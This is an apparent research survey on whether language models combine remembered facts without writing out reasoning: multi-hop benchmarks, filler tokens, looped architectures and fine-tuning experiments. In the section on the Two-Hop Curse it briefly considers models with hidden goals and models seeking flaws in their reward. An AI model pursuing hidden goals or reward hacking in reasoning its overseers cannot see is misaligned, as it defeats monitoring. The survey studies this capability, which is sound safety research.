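Greenblatt built his questions from facts that link a number to something else, such as a famous person's age at death, an element's atomic number, the winner of a numbered award, or the order in which a US state joined the Union. A fact that ends in a number can lead into any fact that starts from one, so he could join facts that nobody would normally mention together. The questions below are built the same way.

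| Hops | Question | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Mozart died? | Mozart → 35 → bromine |
| Three | What is the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals the age at which Mozart died? | Mozart → 35 → West Virginia → rhododendron |
| Four | Which element's atomic number equals the age at death of the man who won Best Actor at the Academy Awards ceremony whose number is the atomic number of neon? | neon → 10 → Spencer Tracy → 67 → holmium |

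Shortcuts are unlikely here, since few texts are likely to connect Mozart with bromine. Guessing is a bigger risk, because many famous people die in their seventies or eighties, and a model that always named an element with an atomic number in that range would sometimes be right. Greenblatt kept the success rate of guessing below 5%, and scores near that level are not evidence that a model combined facts.

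| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4's three-hop score is within the range of guessing, and Opus 4's is only slightly above it. Of the three models, only Gemini 3 Pro clearly chained three facts. On four hops, every model scored near chance.

The scores do not rise with every release. Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about six months later. Anthropic does not publish the size of either model, so Opus 4 may have done better because it is larger, or because Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 in a way that did less for immediate answers. A model can improve in general without getting better at combining facts it remembers.

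Greenblatt's main caveat concerns Gemini 3 Pro. Google does not let users switch off the model's built-in reasoning, so he used a workaround to make it answer immediately. If the workaround sometimes failed, some of the 60% would come from in-context reasoning that he could not see. The four-hop result is some evidence that this did not happen often. Models that write out their reasoning seldom fail at chains of well-known facts, so if Gemini had often reasoned before answering, it should have answered many four-hop questions correctly.

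### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 60% on two hops and 34% on three depend on the prompt. With the question alone, it scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt got the higher scores by adding filler tokens after the question. Repeating the question several times has a similar effect. Filler or repeats raised Opus 4 from 17% to 31% on two hops. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled in all three comparisons.

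Filler turned about a quarter of Gemini's two-hop failures into successes (14 of 54 percentage points), so at least those failures were not due to a shortage of layers. A transformer runs the same stack of layers at every position in the text, and each position can read what earlier positions computed in lower layers. Filler adds positions but no layers, so it cannot lengthen the longest possible series of dependent steps. It can only give the network more room to work in parallel, for instance by running a lookup at several positions.

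Repeating the question may also help because a model processes text from left to right. It processes the first words of a question before it has seen the rest, but in the second copy it can use the complete question at every word.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what a network does at these extra positions, using two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). In one task, the model had to recall a name, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, and give its last letter. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2. Rows of dots worked about as well as counting, while scrambled sequences worked less well on a related task. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the network uses the extra positions to work on the question.

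The researchers then converted the hidden states at the filler positions into predicted tokens, much as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had done to look for Stevie Wonder. When the model had to add two remembered numbers, the first number was readable at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The total appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the total was missing. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, as in many of the two-hop failures in *Hopping Too Late*.

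When the model solved systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as when it answered immediately without filler. But in a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This supports the view that filler spreads a single pass over more positions without letting the model take more steps.

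To check that the answer depends on what the network computes at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored contents of those positions with contents from a different question. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Other models benefit less from filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and on four-digit multiplication. Neither task requires chaining facts, but the results show how much the benefit varies. The table shows accuracy for six of the models, without and with a count from 1 to 100 as filler.

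| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The large gain for Opus 4.6 is less certain than the others because Anthropic's interface does not let researchers write the start of that model's reply, and this may bias which replies count. The same applies to GPT-5.2.

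The kind of filler matters too. For Qwen3-235B, the fillers that hurt most when the prompt contained no worked examples were among the most helpful when it contained ten. A model that seems to gain nothing from filler may therefore just need a different kind. Greenblatt's scores measure how well each model did with the prompts he tried, so a comparison between two models partly reflects how well those prompts suited each one.

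Filler may also help in ways unrelated to the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading any earlier text, multiplication scores still improved in one setting, so that gain cannot have come from extra work on the problem. They suggest that the added tokens change how the model distributes its attention. No one has run the same test on fact chains.

The ability to use filler seems to be fairly new. Brauer and colleagues recount that in 2023, researchers replaced chains of thought with rows of full stops in commercial models and found no benefit. Gemini and Claude models now benefit from filler without being specially trained to use it. Some of the progress since GPT-4 is therefore in using extra positions, and a test without filler would miss it.

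### ImplicitHop and the effect of longer chains

Greenblatt's questions go up to four hops. ImplicitHop, published by Detkov and colleagues in October 2026, goes up to six and compares facts that a model has to remember with facts it can read in the prompt. The researchers built each chain by starting from a popular entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and following relations at random. They used 30 relations that have only one answer, such as a film's director, a company's founder or a person's father. A three-hop question might ask for the birth year of the father of the director of *Jaws*.

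They discarded any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked in Wikidata, because a model could then skip a step. They also discarded chains in which one entity's name contained the name of a later entity. This left 200 chains of each length from one hop to six. The scores from memory are composition rates, because they count only chains whose individual facts the model could state.

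The Wikidata results cover DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off and no filler. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, their accuracy fell from 37–64% on two hops to at most 12% on four and 2–6% on six. When the facts were in the prompt, with invented names, every model scored at least 94% on three hops, but accuracy fell on longer chains. Kimi's dropped from 99% on three hops to 81% on four, 58% on five and 29% on six. DeepSeek was at chance by five hops and Nemotron by six.

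The gap between the two conditions fits Balesni and colleagues' explanation, in which a fact stored in the weights is available only at certain layers. A fact in the prompt is available to many layers through attention. The number of layers still limits how many lookups a model can do in sequence, which would explain why even chains in the prompt fail beyond a certain length.

Detkov and colleagues also gave the models the facts under their real names, so that they could use both the prompt and their memory. At six hops, accuracy rose to 36–71%, compared with 4–29% for the prompt alone and 2–6% for memory alone. The gain is larger than the two separate scores would suggest, possibly because real names carry associations. If a question mentions *Jaws*, for example, a model may find the right lines in the prompt more easily when they name Spielberg than when they use an invented name. In that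 case, some of the improvement would come from partial shortcuts rather than better chaining.

Models also struggle to follow some chains whose links are all in the prompt. In the other half of ImplicitHop, the prompt lists the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, with about three connections per point, and the model has to name a point exactly two connections away from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. A random guess would be right about 14% of the time, since roughly eight points lie two steps away.

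This task seems close to the two-hop Wikidata chains in the prompt, on which the same models scored 100%, but it is harder in two ways. Each point has several neighbours, so the model has no single next step to follow. It must also check that the point it names is not a direct neighbour. Twelve other models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same sharp drop between one step and two, so size alone evidently does not remove it.

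ImplicitHop offers no equivalent evidence on size for remembered facts, since its Wikidata results cover only the three large model families.

### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies' two-hop results look similar, at 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37–64% for the open models, but several differences in method affect the comparison.

Detkov and colleagues report composition rates, while Greenblatt reports the share of all questions answered correctly. In Greenblatt's figures, a model that does not know when someone died gets the question wrong however well it combines facts. If Gemini knew 95% of the single facts, and knowing one fact were independent of knowing another, it would know both facts for about 90% of the two-hop questions. Its 60% score would then correspond to a composition rate of about 66%.

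The types of question also differ, and the open models probably had the easier ones. Yang and colleagues found that the best models of 2024 combined facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Greenblatt's questions often use a number as the bridge, which is similar to a year. Many of ImplicitHop's bridges are people, which may be easier because text about a film, for example, often goes on to discuss its director.

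Shortcuts could also raise the ImplicitHop scores, because the researchers checked Wikidata for direct links but did not search training text, which Yang, Kassner and colleagues did for SOCRATES.

Greenblatt's prompts, by contrast, favor Gemini, because his best figures include filler tokens and ImplicitHop used none. The fairest comparison is therefore with Gemini's 46%. If we allow for the easier questions, the known facts and the possible shortcuts, the open models are probably further behind Gemini 3 Pro than the raw percentages suggest. Measuring how far behind they are would require running both sets of questions on the same models.

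The studies agree more firmly on what happens as chains get longer. Suppose that a model joins one fact to the next with probability r each time, and that each join is independent of the others. A question with k hops has k − 1 joins, so:

expected accuracy = r^(k − 1)

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two hops is 60%, so r is 0.60. The formula predicts 36% on three hops, close to the 34% Greenblatt measured, and 22% on four, where the actual score was near chance. For the best open model in ImplicitHop, r is 0.64, which predicts 26% on four hops, but the highest actual score was 12%. For the weakest open model, r is 0.37 and the formula predicts only 5%, so its scores cannot show whether accuracy declines faster than predicted.

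The formula ignores unknown facts, which lower accuracy more on longer chains, but the effect is too small to explain the gap. If Gemini knew 95% of the single facts, it would know all four facts for 81% of the questions. Kimi's scores decline similarly when the facts are in the prompt. It kept 82% of its accuracy from three hops to four, 72% from four to five, and only half from five to six.

This pattern suggests that a model can make a few lookups in one pass and then runs out of something, most likely layers. A steady risk of error at each join would not produce it. This limit is separate from the one that filler eases, because filler raised accuracy on two and three hops but left four-hop scores near chance. Neither study looked inside the models at the point where they fail, so this explanation is inferred from the scores.

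### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra appears to get past this limit. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani compared it with OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions, most of which he had made up so that they could not have been in either model's training data. The prompt told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning in any of the 540 replies from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

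One set of questions extends the same chain one step at a time. The shortest asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The three steps are to identify the inventor, count the letters in his surname, and find the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replace Belgrade with a description that the model has to work out first.

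| How the question identifies Belgrade | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the last national capital downstream on the Danube, as the question has it | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

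Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can answer questions of four to five hops, including some that rely on fairly rare facts, while Sol can answer questions of two or three.

The test has weaknesses. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so there are only about seven likely elements, and a guess would be right perhaps one time in seven. Astra's 20% on the longest version is 4 correct answers out of 20, which guessing could produce, though its scores on four and five steps are much too high for that. All the runs in each row also use the same question, so they measure how reliably the model answers that question and are weak evidence of how it does on others of the same length. Some steps, such as counting letters, are not fact lookups. Subramani describes the study as unsystematic and thinks the number of hops marked on his charts may be off by one.

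A broader set of tests points the same way. *Think Fast*, an earlier project, collected tasks that models have to do without a chain of thought, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives Astra's results on them. On N-hop lookup, a task with 1,000 questions of up to ten hops, Astra answered every question correctly and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The task's name suggests that the facts are in the prompt, and nothing in the post contradicts this. If so, the task is like ImplicitHop's chains from the prompt, on which Kimi scored 29% at six hops, and the result is little evidence about remembered facts.

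The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large gain in mathematics. It estimated how long a person would take to solve the problems that a model can solve in one forward pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports estimates of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Size may not be the main reason for Astra's lead. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports, first published by The Information, that the model uses "recurrent depth", in which the network sends its hidden states through some of its layers more than once. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, said that the coverage had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited how much the model loops.

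Like Biran and colleagues' back-patching, looping addresses the problem of facts that sit in layers the computation has already passed, but it does so in every forward pass. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposed a looped architecture for this purpose a few weeks before Astra's release. In that paper, models that knew both facts could combine them reliably if the second fact was of a kind that had already served as a second hop in training, and failed otherwise. When the same layers perform both lookups, a fact does not have to be available in separate places for use as a first and a second hop.

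Subramani thinks looping could help a great deal even though, by his account, the longest series of steps Astra can perform in one pass is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Each loop lets the network retrieve facts from its early layers again, and it passes on the whole hidden state, which carries far more information than a single written word. He reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not looping, but he finds this unsatisfying because greater intelligence must itself work through some mechanism. Astra differs from Sol in architecture and probably also in size and training, and outsiders cannot test the effect of each difference separately.

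Astra also still benefits from filler tokens. Adding 500 of them raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. Whatever looping contributes, the network evidently also lacks room to work in parallel on hard problems. Filler could not raise accuracy on N-hop lookup because Astra already answered every question correctly.

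## Combining facts taught by fine-tuning

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and the open models in ImplicitHop all come from tests on natural facts, where the models may have used shortcuts. Researchers can rule out shortcuts by fine-tuning a model on invented facts. When they did this in 2024, even GPT-4o could not combine two new facts when it had to answer immediately. Researchers later traced much of the failure to the form in which training stores a fact. The limited evidence on model size suggests that larger models have the same problem.

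### The invented spouses

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the fine-tuning data contained both the single facts and a two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with one answer that wrote out the reasoning and one that gave the city immediately. The researchers included these examples to encourage the model to learn a general way to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the data contained only the single facts, in separate documents, and the two-hop questions were the test. Every question came in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

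After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o had all learned the individual facts, and they did well on the test questions when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance.

As a more sensitive test, the researchers also measured the loss, which shows how improbable a model finds a given answer. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the correct city was almost the same as the loss on a random city from the test set throughout training, so the models had not learned even a weak link between Russ and Showing. Removing the two-hop examples from Llama's training data made no difference to its immediate answers, so the examples had not taught it a general method.

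Llama could answer some questions immediately when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten other chains. The success with shared documents may not involve composition, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing trains the model to expect Showing after Russ. Accuracy fell when the researchers put facts about three other chains between the two relevant facts. With ten other chains, it fell to chance, though the loss was still slightly better than for random answers.

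### Two repairs that did not work

If the only obstacle were the order in which the layers hold the two facts, about half of the chains should still have worked. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training only the early layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages, then only the middle layers on the birth cities. This put the facts in the right order for a single forward pass, but the model still failed to combine them.

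They also added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for representing Hay in layer 10 whenever it read a description such as "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this on the training chains but did not do it on the test chains.

The researchers suggested a different cause. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" trains the network to produce Hay as an output, while learning "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to respond to Hay as an input. Ordinary training doesn't push the network to represent Hay the same way in both roles, so the result of the first lookup may be unusable in the second. A written chain of thought avoids this mismatch because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as input.

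### One invented fact and one natural fact

Balesni, Korbak and Evans later retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and added an experiment that changed its conclusion. They taught Llama 3 8B facts that linked invented people to real things, in 17 sets of about 20 facts each. For example, one fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The two-hop questions asked for something the model could know from pretraining, such as who created the language.

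The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions immediately, a composition rate of roughly 31% if knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other. The people were invented, so the model could not have seen them with the answers in pretraining. The researchers did not test questions that combine a natural first fact with an invented second one.

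The first version of the paper described the failure as complete and compared it to the reversal curse. It suggested that language models might lack a general ability to reason without writing out the steps. Tests on natural facts seemed to support this, because nine models of the time scored 0% without a chain of thought on more than half of the question categories. The researchers suspected that the successes came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining. If models did have this limit, a model with hidden goals would find it harder to pursue them.

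The retitled version says that models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. It warns that failures in artificial experiments can mislead as much as successes on natural facts. It also says that trivia questions are probably not a good guide to dangerous reasoning. A model looking for flaws in its reward, for example, may have most of the relevant facts in its context, where they are easier to combine.

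Neither version of the experiment shows much about the effect of model size. When both facts were invented, all four models scored at chance, so their results could not reveal a trend. The researchers could compute the loss only for the two smallest models, so they would have missed a weak effect in GPT-4o. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini even with a chain of thought, which they thought might be a side effect of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A trend could have shown up in the experiment with one natural fact, but that experiment used a single model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers say it is unclear how the ability scales.

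### Facts a network can state but not use

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examines the same failure in a model whose training data the researchers controlled completely. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 facts, for 40,000 in total. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on each of these facts individually and on 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions used only 95% of the facts, referred to here as practised, and left the other 5% unpractised. The model could recall both kinds almost perfectly, so any difference between them had to come from whether the two-hop training questions had used them.

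The researchers also trained a looped version, which runs its hidden states through the same layers twice. The table shows how both versions did on new two-hop questions.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Reached 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
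| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

Longer training did not help the standard transformer when the second fact was unpractised.

The hidden states suggest why. In a two-hop question, the network had identified the bridge entity by the fifth of its eight layers, and the upper layers then had to look up a fact about it. In a question about a single fact, the network already had the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output, a step that a linear formula could reproduce almost exactly. Training on single facts therefore taught the upper layers to pass on an answer without looking up another fact. A fact that the model had seen only on its own was present in the lower layers but missing from the layers where the second lookup happens.

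To check this, the researchers trained the upper layers further, presenting the unpractised facts as hidden states instead of words. This training contained no two-hop questions, yet accuracy improved substantially on the questions the standard model had failed.

The first fact is less demanding, since the network only has to represent an entity in the same way whichever fact leads to it. The researchers tested for this by replacing the hidden state for the bridge entity with one from a different fact that had the same answer. Early in training, the replacement made the model answer incorrectly, but later it did not. This change came earlier for practised facts than for unpractised ones, and in both cases it coincided with better scores on the matching two-hop questions.

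These results fit the pattern in the experiments with Llama 3 8B. The birth cities of the invented test spouses had appeared only as single facts, so the model had never used them as a second hop. Facts about Scala came from pretraining, where some of them had probably been used as a second hop, for instance in text that mentions the creator of somebody's favourite language. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* gives related evidence from small models. The amount of information they could store suggested that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if it can write out its reasoning.

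### Whether looping solves the problem

With a more modern design based on Llama, the looped transformer scored 83% when only the second fact was unpractised and 54% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the scores were 74–79% and 62–66% respectively. These scores are still far above the standard model's, and the looped transformer needed no extra training on the unpractised facts. Because the same layers do both lookups, they have to handle a word and a hidden state in the same form.

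Zhang and Chen give reason to doubt that looping would help language models as much (*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, 2026). They point out that controlled studies of two-hop reasoning train a network to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. When they trained a standard transformer, a looped one and a third design called DiscoLoop to predict every token, all three failed almost every question whose bridge entity had not appeared in a two-hop training example.

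Zhang and Chen's test is also harder because the entities it uses as bridges had never been bridges before. In the August study, each entity had about 19 practised facts on average, so the bridge in a test question had almost certainly been a bridge many times, even if the particular second fact was unpractised. Zhang and Chen's test is closer to the experiment with Russ and Hay, since Hay appeared in just two facts and in no two-hop example.

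They then built a looped design, called Baton, that passes the bridge entity to the second loop in the form the network uses for words it reads, as a sort of internal chain of thought. When training covered only the answer, two of its three variants got nearly all of these two-hop questions right. When training covered every token, as it ordinarily does, accuracy rose and then declined. The model still recalled both facts, but it failed more often at the second hop.

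Changing the training data can also help. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that adding a trivial task, in which the model maps each bridge entity to itself, reliably produced two-hop reasoning on new combinations in synthetic settings. Without that task, a network can learn the two single facts using unrelated internal features. Ma and colleagues used a similar method against the reversal curse. Models may get the same kind of benefit for natural entities without the added task, since pretraining text mentions those entities in many roles.

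Training on more data is another option, but Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of hops.

### Storing a fact in the form the next step needs

The August study trained small networks from scratch. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) looked for the same kind of mismatch in pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The main experiment changed a fact that the model had already learned. For example, Shi fine-tuned a model to say that Yulia Lipnitskaya, a Russian figure skater, is a citizen of Latvia, and then asked for the official language of her country. The model had learned the new fact, but it answered with the bridge entity, "Latvia", instead of the language.

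The test had 213 questions of this kind from MQuAKE, a public collection. In each, the first fact was new, and the model could know the second from pretraining. The table compares plain fine-tuning with the unmodified model's performance on the same chains with the original facts. The last column gives results for a training method that Shi calls LEGIBLE.

| Model | Original facts | New fact, plain fine-tuning | New fact, LEGIBLE |
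|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

These are raw scores. Adjusting for whether the models knew both facts would raise them only slightly in the three smaller models, which recalled 97–100% of the new facts and knew 86–91% of the second facts. The scoring was lenient, giving a model credit if the right name appeared anywhere in a short reply to either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule that also rejected any reply naming the bridge entity or the old answer, the order stayed the same, and the three smaller models scored 11–21% after plain fine-tuning, 30–37% with their original facts and 45–53% with LEGIBLE.

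Shi then looked at the hidden state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". If a model can use the new fact, this state should resemble its state when it reads the word "Latvia". Near the end of the layers where the second hop reads the bridge, the state in Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. The fine-tuned model could say "Latvia", but its second hop mostly still used Russia.

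To test whether this was the cause, Shi replaced the hidden state with the unmodified model's hidden state for "This is about Latvia" and changed nothing else. On one version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 21–28% to 54–55% across several fine-tuning methods, slightly above its 51% with the original facts. The other two models rose to 35–51%, close to their scores with the original facts. Inserting the hidden state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup therefore still worked, and the failure was in the first lookup's output.

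LEGIBLE builds this correction into training. Besides teaching the model the new sentence, it penalises the distance between the two states:

distance = |h − e|² ÷ |e|²

Here h is the model's hidden state at the end of the description, and e is the unmodified model's hidden state when it reads the entity's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the typical distance between them was 0.70 before training, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.16 with LEGIBLE. Another term keeps the hidden states for descriptions of other people from shifting, so that the model does not associate everyone with Latvia.

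The method uses no two-hop questions, so the gain is hard to attribute to practice at the task. A rival method that adds written reasoning exercises about each new fact scored only 27–34% on the three smaller models. When Shi pulled the hidden state towards the form the network uses to output the word "Latvia", accuracy fell to 22–23%. This supports the suggestion by Balesni and colleagues that the network represents an entity differently as output than as input, though according to Shi, the training terms Balesni's team built to fix this aimed at the wrong target.

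Shi also reran their experiment with invented people and real things. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B scored 8% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 9%, presumably by guessing. Plain fine-tuning raised these scores to 17% and 11%, so it gave Qwen2.5-7B almost no ability to combine the facts. With LEGIBLE, the models scored 49% and 41%. When the question named the real thing directly, they scored 67% and 66%.

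Natural facts can also be stored in a form that is hard to use. Shi used LEGIBLE to train Qwen2.5-7B again on facts it already knew. Accuracy on two-hop questions whose second relation had not appeared in this training rose from 75% to 89%, whereas plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Natural and synthetic facts may therefore differ only in degree, with pretraining leaving many facts in a usable form and fine-tuning leaving few.

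Shi's account and the August study differ on one point. In the small networks, an unpractised first fact combined well with a practised second one, while in Shi's models a new first fact usually failed to combine with a natural second one. Training time could explain this, because the small networks came to represent unpractised entities consistently only late in a long run, and fine-tuning is short. Shi's models also had an older fact competing with the new one, which could explain the difference too. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

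Shi's main test does not require a model to combine two new facts. Doing so would raise both problems, since the first fact would produce the bridge in the wrong form and the second would be missing from the layers where it is needed. This may be why models scored at chance when both facts were invented but well above chance when only one was.

### Whether larger models close the gap

Shi's two Qwen2.5 models offer the only direct comparison of original and fine-tuned facts at different sizes. From 7 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 7 points with the original facts, 8 points with plain fine-tuning and 7 points with LEGIBLE, so size seems to have helped all three about equally. The gap between the original facts and plain fine-tuning was 24 points in the smaller model and 23 in the larger. Plain fine-tuning's score rose from 56% to 62% of the score with the original facts, but with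 213 questions, a change that small could easily be chance. Shi concludes that scale did not remove the failure for existing methods, which is fair for a doubling in size but is little evidence about models a hundred times larger.

Models have failed almost completely in all known tests of combining two synthetic facts. Balesni and colleagues found chance-level answers in models ranging from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and the much smaller models that Karmim and colleagues pretrained on invented biographies also scored near zero. Over the same period, scores on natural facts rose a great deal. If newer models still cannot combine two fine-tuned facts, the gap between natural and synthetic facts has widened since 2024, and tests on natural facts are a poor guide to what a model can do with facts it has just learned.

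No known study has tested fine-tuned facts on a frontier model of 2026. Detkov and colleagues, Greenblatt, and Subramani all used natural facts when they tested recent models on remembered facts. Outside researchers could repeat the experiment with invented spouses on the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, whose weights are public, although fine-tuning models of that size is expensive.

The proposed explanations predict different outcomes. If a network must store each fact a second time before it can use it as a second hop, a larger model has more room for the extra copy, but fine-tuning on single facts still does not train it to make one. On that view, adding parameters alone would help little, while training text that uses a fact in many roles would help at any size. A looped model might not need the second copy. If GPT-6 Astra does loop as reported, the August study suggests that it should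 combine newly taught facts better than earlier models, but Zhang and Chen's results suggest that looping would not be enough.

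## Separating the number of parameters from the amount of training data

The experiments on fine-tuned facts suggest that a model of any size combines a fact with others more easily if its training text used that fact in many roles. Larger models are usually trained on more text, so part of the apparent effect of size may be an effect of exposure. Comparing released models can't reveal how large that part is. Hoffmann et al. (2022) found that, for a fixed computing budget, developers should increase parameters and training tokens in proportion. In a series of models built by this rule, a model with ten times the parameters has also been trained on about ten times as many occurrences of a typical fact, so a curve that fits performance against parameter count will fit it equally well against exposure.

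Researchers can separate the effects of parameter count and training data by training models of several sizes on several token budgets from the same collection of text. Differences between token budgets at one size then come from the amount of text, and differences between sizes at one budget come from the number of parameters. The Pythia models vary in size but share the same training data, so they cover only one budget. The saved snapshots of OLMo 7B roughly cover several budgets at one size, although a snapshot from the middle of training is not quite the same as a model whose developers planned for that amount of text. Training models from scratch on invented facts takes less compute and lets researchers control how often each fact appears, in what wording, and whether it ever appears combined with another.

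### A partial grid with ordinary text

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* covers a small part of such a grid. He trained standard transformers with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens from the same collection of web text, and also trained the smallest size on two trillion. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects that depends largely on knowledge stored in the weights.

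| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 44.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 45.5% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 53.2% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 60.6% |

Doubling the training text added 1 point to the MMLU score, less than the 2–3 points by which scores fluctuate between checkpoints. Multiplying the parameters by 2.3 added almost 9 points. This is good evidence that parameters limit a small model's knowledge after a trillion tokens of training, but weak evidence about larger models, which might have gained more from a second trillion. The runs with the longer budget also used different batch sizes and learning rates, so Allen-Zhu treats comparisons between the two budgets as illustrative. Training the remaining combinations of model size and data would be expensive, because one run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens costs about $100,000.

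Of the same models, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters clearly beat guessing on the two-hop test of shared birth years. The smaller ones could find a single stated birth year almost perfectly, so their failure was in combining two statements. All three sizes trained on the same text, so the gain must have come from the larger network, through either its width or its extra layers (32, compared with 24 and 26). The runs do not show whether the largest model would have succeeded with less text, or whether the 3-billion model would have caught up with more.

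The facts in this test are in the prompt, so the results are evidence about whether a network has learned to compose facts, but not about whether it can recall them from its weights.

Even for that skill, a large model and many training tokens were not enough. Allen-Zhu trained six other 8-billion-parameter designs on the same trillion tokens, replacing attention with a running memory that needs less computation. All six scored close to chance. In an earlier part of the series, a slightly modified transformer with at most 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at a synthetic multi-hop task because its training text contained examples of that task. The two tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that web text provides little training in following links between statements. Allen-Zhu recommends adding synthetic multi-hop examples early in pretraining.

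### Storing a fact and being able to produce it

Storage is the ability most clearly linked to parameter count. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on invented biographies and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 14 billion bits for a model with 7 billion parameters. A birth year chosen from 60 possible years carries log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, so storing it would take roughly three parameters.

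Other estimates of capacity per parameter are somewhat higher or depend on how often the training data is repeated. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, as well as work by Lu and colleagues, who found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows linearly with its size. They estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. If that is roughly right, storage still limits models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and recall of obscure facts should keep improving as models grow.

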